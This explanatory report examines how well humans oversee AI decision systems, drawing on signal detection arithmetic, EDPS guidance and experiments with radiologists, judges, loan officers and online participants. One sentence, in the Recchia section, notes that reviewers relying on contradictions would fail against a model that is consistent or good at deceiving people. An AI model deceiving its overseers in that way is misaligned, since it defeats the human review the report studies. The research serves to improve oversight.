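Monitoring an AI system is difficult partly because most of its outputs are right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) used *signal detection theory* to analyse monitoring in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people pick out faint signals from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. The theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, which is how readily they judge an output to be wrong. Someone who overrides every output catches every error but shows no sensitivity, because they also reject every right output.

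An invented example shows why the difference matters. An AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at all 1,000 and overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Because each decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong decisions | 30 corrected | 20 errors remain |
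| 950 right decisions | 95 new errors | 855 stay right |

The organisation ends up with 20 + 95 = 115 errors, more than double the 50 it would have had without the reviewer. The reviewer might never suspect this, because they caught most of the AI's mistakes and agreed with it in the great majority of cases.

The general condition for review to reduce errors is easy to derive. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. After review, the error rate is *p*(1 − *h*) from the mistakes that remain plus (1 − *p*)*f* from the new ones. This is lower than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*f* is less than *hp*, which means

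*f* < *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In the example, the reviewer corrects 30 errors, so the review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions. That limit is 0.6 × 0.05/0.95, or about 3.2%. This means that more than half of all overrides must be correct, but only 30 of the 125 in the example are.

The limit becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who caught 60% of its mistakes would reduce errors only by overriding fewer than about 0.6% of its right decisions. The reviewer in the example, with an *f* of 10%, would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than once in seven decisions. Oversight that worked well with an early version of a system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the reviewer does the job as well as before. The condition is stricter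 still for decisions with more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so only overrides that end in the right answer should count towards *h*.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose that missing a bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. When the AI reports no bleed, an override either corrects a miss or creates a false alarm, so the limit on *f* is ten times as high. With the same *p* and *h* as before, it would be about 32%, and a reviewer with an *f* of 10% would do more good than harm. When the AI reports a bleed, an override either removes a false alarm or creates a miss, so the limit is only a tenth of the original, about 0.3%. In general, the limit is the original one multiplied by the harm of the error an override might correct and divided by the harm of the error it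 might create. A hospital would also need separate values of *p* and *h* for each kind of output, because a tool may be wrong much more often when it reports a bleed than when it does not.

Overriding less often would help the reviewer only a little. Signal detection theory usually assumes that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, someone who catches 60% of the errors while overriding 10% of the right decisions has a sensitivity of about 1.5, meaning the peaks of the curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart. If this reviewer set the best threshold for how much evidence to require before overriding, they would catch about one error in eight and leave roughly 47 errors a day instead of 50. A reviewer with twice the sensitivity would leave about 20 at their own best threshold.

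Real data may not follow such smooth curves, and research on human reviewers has produced mixed results. But the calculation suggests that telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI will often achieve little, or make things worse. Reviewers need to get better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct decisions, which depends heavily on their working conditions.

### Time, authority, training and tools

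If one person reviewed all 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day without a break, they would have about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough to check whether a photograph shows someone driving, but not to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The comparison comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper recommends that organisations allow enough time for the kind of judgement they are asking for.

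A reviewer can spend more time on each decision by reviewing fewer of them. Suppose that 30 of the AI's 50 errors are among the 100 decisions that it rates as least certain. If the reviewer looks only at those 100, they have almost five minutes for each. Even if the extra time doesn't improve their judgement, they correct 18 of the 30 errors and introduce 7, which leaves 19. The 20 errors among the decisions that nobody reviews bring the total to 39, compared with 115 when the same person reviewed everything.

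Having people review just the AI's uncertain decisions works only if its mistakes are concentrated there. The EDPS warns that when people review only a sample, errors in the remaining cases can go unnoticed, especially if the system performs worse for particular groups. An organisation that reviews the uncertain cases should therefore also check a random sample of the confident ones.

Overseers also need to be able to use their authority without fearing for their jobs. The EDPS notes that they may hold back because the system could later prove right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a subtler penalty in judging staff by how many cases they complete. Overrides take longer than approvals, so careful employees look slow even if nobody criticises them for overriding. The simplest remedy is to stop evaluating overseers by case counts. The EDPS adds that when something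 goes wrong, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts, or why the instructions were unclear, before blaming the person who missed the problem.

The EDPS includes a version of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, but it requires agency instead of self-control. By agency it means being able to override the system when appropriate. A tired employee with a supportive manager has agency in this sense but may lack self-control. The EDPS addresses tiredness separately, by recommending that organisations give overseers stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours.

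It recommends teaching overseers how the system works and where it tends to fail, what they are allowed to do, and how to take back control. They should practise on cases that the system got wrong, since research has found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias. They should also learn which errors matter most. A patient may die if a clinic misses her breast cancer, whereas a bank that wrongly blocks a payment annoys a customer. In signal detection terms, practising on failures should improve an overseer's sensitivity, while learning the consequences of errors helps them decide how much evidence to require before overriding the system. If a task has no objectively correct answer, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, overseers also need criteria for a good decision.

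The interface should give overseers enough information without overloading them, and should hand over control early enough for them to react. Even the colours on the screen can encourage people to accept a result too quickly. The EDPS suggests that, when there is time, overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Sterz and colleagues explain that a number can act as an *anchor*, so that a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant starts to notice the facts that fit it. They report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect somewhat, but also makes them like the system less. This extra step also uses up much of the time the organisation had hoped to save.

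The EDPS recommends occasional exercises, such as simulated anomalies, to keep overseers alert when failures are rare. These exercises can also test how well the oversight works. It also recommends the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person checks important decisions. The second person can review the first one's conclusion, or the two can judge the case separately so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second.

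The benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If two reviewers like the one in the example make independent mistakes, and an override requires both to agree, they will override 36% of the AI's wrong decisions but only 1% of its right ones. That leaves about 42 errors, fewer than the AI makes alone. If either reviewer can override the AI alone, they will catch 84% of its mistakes but end up with almost 190 errors, because they will also reverse 19% of its right decisions. In practice, the same cases tend to confuse both people, so a second reviewer adds less protection than this calculation suggests. Adding one also doubles the cost, and each reviewer would still have only 29 seconds per case.

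### Overseers who regraded everything

Even people who know their job is to oversee an AI may start doing the AI's job instead. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with twelve computer scientists and psychologists who had experience grading students. Each participant received two exercises with 41 answers each, which an OpenAI model had already graded. They had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The organisers told them that university rules required a human to oversee the system and look for possible errors.

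Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this, and many said that the AI had only given them extra work. Some felt useless or bored. One participant looked for answers that the AI had given full marks, because this seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt guilty about taking points away from students.

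The participants came up with better strategies when they discussed the exercise afterwards. They suggested checking unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be less reliable, or concentrating on students who had narrowly failed. One person who had tried to prevent students from failing because of an AI error enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. That goal gave the work a purpose, but it meant looking only for students who had received too few points. A university that wanted accurate grades would still have needed someone to look for students who had received too many.

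The participants blamed part of their behaviour on the materials. One said the layout of the answers had made them revert to their old grading habits, and another thought knowing more about the AI would have made it easier to switch to overseeing it. When Faas and colleagues asked the groups to design a better interface on paper, two deliberately left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and included only a button for finishing the whole task. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could choose which to check. Some wanted the AI to show how confident it was, and one group separated finding errors from correcting them.

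Removing the "accept" button is a clever idea, because a button beside every answer suggests that the overseer has to judge every answer. But it would be a mistake where the law requires a person to approve each decision. Two groups suggested giving the AI a human-like or animal character so that they would feel less alone, but Faas and colleagues note that a human-like AI may increase bias.

The workshops were small, and the researchers studied what participants said and designed, not whether the new interfaces would help them catch more errors. The workshops are still good evidence that an instruction to "oversee" is too vague, because most of the participants misunderstood what the job required even though they were experienced graders with a clear set of model answers. An employer could avoid some of this confusion by telling overseers which errors to look for, how many cases to check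 and when to stop.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers who write about *meaningful human control* ask both whether the overseer can do the job and whether the system responds to people in the right way. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a common safeguard was to keep an operator somewhere in the process leading to an attack. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this requirement much too loose, because operators often have little time, see only part of the situation, and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

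In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a more demanding account from a theory of free will, which holds that people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and they can take responsibility for them. They apply this to machines through two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support systems. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does, so that its actions can be traced back to someone who can answer for them.

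Suppose a hospital wants its scan-reading tool to flag weaker signs of bleeding in patients who take blood thinners, because a small bleed is more dangerous for them. If the staff can adjust the tool to do this, its behaviour tracks their reasons. If the manufacturer has fixed one threshold for all patients, a radiologist could satisfy all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and override the tool whenever it missed something, but it would still sort scans by priorities that the hospital rejects.

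According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, engineers have traditionally focused on the causal connection between a controller and a machine, whereas tracking concerns how closely the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons and goals. A car's emergency brakes may track the driver's wish not to hit anyone even though the driver has no time to intervene. A machine with a stop button can still fail tracking if it pursues the wrong goal until someone presses the button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is stricter, holding that a system fails tracking if it runs autonomously and allows intervention only in extreme situations. That seems too strong, since designers can build people's reasons into a system in advance, but it is a sensible warning about systems that will meet situations their designers did not foresee.

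Tracing is useful when an organisation divides oversight between several people. DWP hides its model from its caseworkers, so they cannot supply the understanding that tracing requires. Someone else in the department has to understand the model and accept responsibility for continuing to use it. A company would fail this test if the developers who understood its hiring software had left and the remaining staff knew only how to operate it, because nobody could answer for the software's choices, even if it worked well.

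Tracking is harder to apply, because people's reasons conflict. A minister may want the DWP model to prevent as much fraud as possible, while a claimant with no money for food wants a quick payment, and both have a legitimate interest in how it behaves. *Many roads lead to Rome* points out that applying the condition means establishing whose reasons count and which are relevant. Researchers can test whether the model responds to a change in the department's priorities, but the test cannot show whether those priorities give enough weight to the claimant. Ministers and officials have to decide how much weight is enough, and they can decide badly even if the model then does exactly what they intended.

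## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

In controlled experiments, people usually catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they also reject some of its correct outputs. On many tasks, they reject at least as many correct outputs as they catch mistakes, so the AI would have done as well or better alone. Most of the evidence comes from short studies in which researchers knew the right answers in advance. These studies are good at showing how people respond to an AI's advice, but they can't show how often staff at a particular hospital or bank catch its mistakes.

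### Teams and their better half

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of MIT used a *meta-analysis* to statistically combine the results of 106 experiments. They included only experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

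The first number matters most to a hospital considering an AI tool for its doctors. For a law on human oversight, the question is whether adding a person to an AI system improves on the system alone. The answer depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, scoring an average of 0.46 higher than the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

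One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast, because the researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the results worse. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

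The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, but only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Most of the work that oversight laws cover consists of decisions, such as approving a loan or rejecting an applicant.

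Results varied greatly around these averages from one experiment to another, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The experiments measured only performance on a task, but a person may be worth including for other reasons, such as hearing an applicant's side of the story. Employers can't know whether the person or the AI system performs better until they test both, and many never do.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis shows no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But AI systems have improved a great deal since the review's data end in mid-2023, so there are probably now more tasks on which the AI is better alone and a human reviewer tends to reduce accuracy.

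### Accepting wrong answers

Even experts follow bad advice surprisingly often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up both the product and its suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

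| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two measured rates to 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than that, and the most experienced group, despite decades of practice, would have beaten it by only about one percentage point.

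The figures compare images that had correct suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 wrongly labeled images without the suggestions. Some of those images may have been hard to read. A clinic would also be unlikely to keep using a tool for long if it was wrong on 30% of mammograms. The experiment is strong evidence that a suggestion can change an expert's reading, but a hospital cannot use it to predict how many errors its own staff will miss.

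Radiologists can at least look at the mammogram and form their own opinion. Recchia and colleagues studied people who lacked the expertise to judge the questions they were given. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was right for three of the four.

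Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer from the model, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. They caught fewer errors than that, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 12, the participant made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, checked it against the rules, or learned nothing useful and still got it right. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, the participant exposed a contradiction or worked out the truth from what the model told them.

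The participants' overall score implies that they also ended up without the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. The model got one answer in four wrong, and participants corrected 38% of those errors, so to match its accuracy they could lose only about 12.5% of its correct answers. They lost more than that, so they did worse than the model despite correcting dozens of its errors.

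In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

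Participants' final accuracy was about 74%. Doing their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, if a long answer about contract law contains nine true statements and one mistake that makes its conclusion wrong, someone who checks only a few of the true statements will trust the answer more.

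Judging by their scores, many participants also seem to have mostly ended up with GPT-4's answers. Among those who received only the answer, without extra help, scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or about two questions. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Ten other people who did the same task without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, but their scores varied three times as much. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the AI seems to have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

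Participants in both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, and some of their successes depended on the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that relying on contradictions would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or good at deceiving people.

### Ignoring good advice and absorbing bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

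The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay after investing it at a profit. The researchers used the results to train two AIs. The "generic" AI used the applicants' gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality.

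Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third saw recommendations from the fair AI, and a third saw recommendations from the generic AI. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

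The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, even though only one had been given a warning. This is discouraging for anyone who expects overseers, such as a bank's loan officers, to reject a biased system once they know about the bias. The experiment did not include people who used the generic AI without a warning, so it cannot show whether the warning had some smaller effect.

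The professionals were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems, but neither influenced them much. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Joint Research Centre's own policy unit has stressed a different finding in each of its summaries. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair systems alike, so someone who read only one summary could worry about the wrong problem.

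The advice still affected who was chosen. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but a nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. Recommendations that change only a few decisions in a hundred can produce a pattern of discrimination if they always favour the same group, and no single overseer would notice.

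The professionals also gave up money by ignoring the AI. The table shows the average repayment on a loan of 100 points and the average number of correct sums.

| Task and AI | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
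| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals without an AI did no better than picking applicants at random, and having one did not significantly improve their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to rely on an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

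The right-hand column probably makes the advice look better than it was. The researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people whom the professionals later chose between and did not test it on a separate group. An algorithm can predict the behaviour of people in its training data more accurately than that of new applicants. The task was also artificial, since a loan officer's experience is little help in guessing who will return money in a game. In interviews with 13 participants, people accepted that the exercise was relevant to their work but criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which may matter more in a real bank than in an experiment.

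In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes, which they call *selective adherence*. They found signs of it among ordinary citizens but not among 1,345 civil servants, tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, to which a discriminatory algorithm had contributed. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials who hadn't heard about the scandal.

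### Judges who overrule risk scores

Many American judges see a computer-generated score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on these tools, found that judges often ignore the score, as they are allowed to do.

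The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges received a score for some decisions and not for others. When judges had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They did not make significantly fewer mistakes with it, either by releasing people who reoffended or by being too strict with people who would not have. A trial of this size doesn't rule out a small benefit, but the result suggests that the score made little difference.

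It is hard to tell whether a judge was wrong to overrule a risk score, because researchers can see what a defendant did only if the judge released them. If a judge jails someone whom the tool rated low-risk, nobody can know whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers sometimes get around this by comparing judges, since courts assign cases to them at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would jail, so the lenient judges' cases provide evidence of what similar defendants do when free.

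Using this method, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their own algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too strict with low-risk people accused of something serious. But these figures come from a simulation of an advanced algorithm, and many of the tools that courts use are much simpler. In one comparison, the tool from the randomised trial made more errors than the judges and would have been unnecessarily harsh, so overruling a tool like that can be good oversight.

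Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm they were overruling. These judges were less likely to release people whose files mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult, facts the researchers had to collect from case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, even though such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information from outside the score, but the better judges seem to have known which information mattered.

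In Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool's recommendations correlated with the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the tool recommended. Judges may have had legitimate reasons for some of these decisions, because a sentence also serves to punish and deter, but the pattern is consistent with racial bias.

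Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them. Courts still have a reason to study judges individually, because judges differ and an average can hide a few whose judgement is better than the tool's.

### Why people trust too much or too little

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that the bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once. Accepting a recommendation saves the effort of checking it, which matters most when a person is busy.

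Relying on an AI is often sensible. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the average participant would have done better by relying on the AI than by checking its output. Reliance causes harm when people agree with wrong output as readily as they do with correct output.

People can also lose trust too quickly. According to research summarised in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, trust tends to drop quickly after a system makes an error, and often does not fully recover even if the system performs well afterwards. Doctors and patients also tend to tolerate fewer errors from an AI than from a human doctor. This reaction depends on people noticing the error, so a tool may lose a lot of trust for an obvious mistake about a patient's age but none for confidently misreading a difficult scan. Staff may then ignore the tool on the cases where it is most useful.

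How early people encounter errors may also matter. The radiologists who rated mammograms saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. If the system had begun with an obvious mistake, they might have rejected more of its later suggestions, including good ones. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals received no feedback on their choices or the AI's, so they had no way to learn how much to trust it, and they told interviewers this was a problem. Many also believed they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone performs in an interview.

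People are likely to pay less attention when errors are rare. If an AI system makes one mistake in 200 cases and an employee reviews 50 cases a day, the employee will encounter a mistake about once every four working days, and might not recognise it. The longer they go without noticing one, the more reason they have to expect the next case to be fine. We can learn little about this problem from the experiments described here, because they used error rates of 25% or 30% and participants were told or shown that errors were common. Real overseers of accurate systems might catch a smaller share of mistakes than the participants did.

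People do not always become more dependent on a tool over time. In Virginia, risk scores influenced judges' sentences less in later years. But judges deal with each defendant in person and have strong views about sentencing, so their experience may not apply to someone who watches a dashboard.

### Losing the skill to notice

An overseer can also lose the ability to do the task they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

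If the AI caused the whole difference, doctors working without it missed an adenoma they would previously have found in roughly one patient in seventeen. The drop appeared within months, in doctors who had already performed thousands of colonoscopies. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. The study's 1,443 colonoscopies are also too few to measure the drop precisely.

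Doctors who rely on the AI to find growths may become less able to notice the ones it misses, which would reduce the benefit of having a doctor check the screen. This is an inference, because the study measured how well doctors did without the AI, not how often they caught its mistakes. A clinic could test it by asking doctors to perform some examinations without AI and tracking their detection rates. This would also give the doctors practice, but patients examined without AI would miss any benefit it provides.

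### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Having people decide before they see an AI's answer is not always enough to stop it from influencing them. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, all participants decided first, and many still ended up following the model. Without a comparison group that skipped this step, the experiments cannot show how much it helped. It may work better for experts with strong opinions of their own than for people whose first answer is little better than a guess.

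Another option is to show people how confident the AI is, so that they know which outputs to check. On average, neither this nor explaining the AI's output made a significant difference to the performance of human–AI teams in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Showing the AI's confidence is therefore not a dependable remedy, although averages over so many different designs may hide some that work, especially if a system's confidence is a reliable guide to its errors.

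Explanations did help in one experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for signs of lung lesions. Those who received explanations with the AI's output had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who did not. Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on images with disease and their accuracy on images without it.

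Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that is the share of diseased images they recognised, the whole improvement came from healthy images, where accuracy must have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more lesions.

Explanations also do not reliably teach people to distrust a poor system. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked and using it for several rounds. The researchers acknowledged that oversight had sometimes succeeded. For example, British child welfare experts, who had their own knowledge to compare with an algorithm's advice, corrected it when it was wrong.

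Recchia and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they saw the best case for each answer. In their first experiment, half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each option before they questioned the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant. The arguments did make people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so the result needs repeating.

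But this method also made participants' probability estimates less accurate. Participants who saw both arguments had a *Brier score* of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who did not. The score measures the gap between the probabilities people state and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Seeing both arguments had made participants more doubtful about a model that was usually right. The method might still be worth using when a missed error would do serious harm, but not for routine decisions.

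In the second experiment, half of the freelancers received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. In the first wave of participants, people with the list were right 72% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful, so people may have spent their 20 minutes researching the wrong ones.

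Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem either. In the second wave, participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, nearly doubling their pay for the question, and their research still made them more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. The group with the list no longer did worse, but the bonus may not be the reason, because the researchers also changed the instructions and the second wave was small. In the first experiment, the chance of a £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

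Feedback is more promising. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, members of the public predicted fairly well whether defendants would reoffend, and they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in other studies that gave no immediate feedback. The studies differed in other ways too, and a real judge may wait months for an outcome or never learn it. But the EDPS recommends practice on past failures, and an employer could give overseers similar feedback during that practice. This would mainly require staff time and work to establish the right answers.

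It may also help to change what the overseer does. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made it again. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these combinations beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. In hiring, for example, software might check whether applicants have the required qualifications while a person judges the interviews. Each would then do something the other does badly, although someone would still have to check that the software read the qualifications correctly.

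## Can a human oversight requirement do harm?

A human oversight requirement can do harm if it reassures an organisation into using a system it should have rejected. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that they create this false sense of security. He cites evidence that people often cannot do the reviewing these policies assign to them. The policies still treat human review as an answer to complaints about the algorithm, so agencies can adopt flawed systems without fixing them. When a system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output, even though that employee did not choose the system.

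Experiments on how often people catch an AI's mistakes give the first claim considerable support. But a useless reviewer leaves people no worse off than having no reviewer, unless the promise of review changes what organisations do.

Suppose that 100 agencies are considering a system that is worse than the process it would replace, and that 50 of them would use it without an oversight rule, each causing one unit of harm. A rule adds reviewers who remove a tenth of the harm, but six more agencies use the system because the rule reassures them. Total harm rises from 50 units to 56 × 0.9 = 50.4. If the reviewers removed half of the harm, the number of agencies using the system would have to more than double for the rule to increase total harm. Green's argument is therefore strongest where review achieves very little, and it needs some evidence that the promise of oversight affects whether agencies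 adopt a system. Three well-known failures provide a partial test.

### Profiling in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to decide what help each unemployed person could get. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system gave each piece of information a score from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles. Interviewees had to choose from fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work.

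About a third of them ended up in the lowest profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this formally excluded them from most job programmes, that they could not appeal, and that the scoring rules were not public. The employee at the desk was therefore the main protection against a bad result. Staff could change a profile but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Polish campaigners attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

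A low override rate does not by itself prove that staff failed, and wrong profiles are hard to identify because nobody can look up a person's true employment potential. The rate may also understate the influence of staff, since they entered the answers and a sympathetic employee could have changed the profile during the interview without recording an override.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used several research methods to study the Polish system and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental shortcuts that lead people to trust machines too much. Teaching staff about those shortcuts would do little to help those whose managers discourage changes to the system's output or who have many people waiting to be seen.

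The Polish case supports Green's claim that people often cannot oversee AI systems as required. It more weakly supports his claim that their presence makes a flawed system look acceptable. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog criticised the system as discriminatory and opaque until the government agreed to scrap it by December 2019. The staff's power to override the system did not silence those critics, although it ran for about five years. The people who ended it challenged the whole scheme, which an employee reviewing a single profile could not have done.

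### Debts that nobody checked

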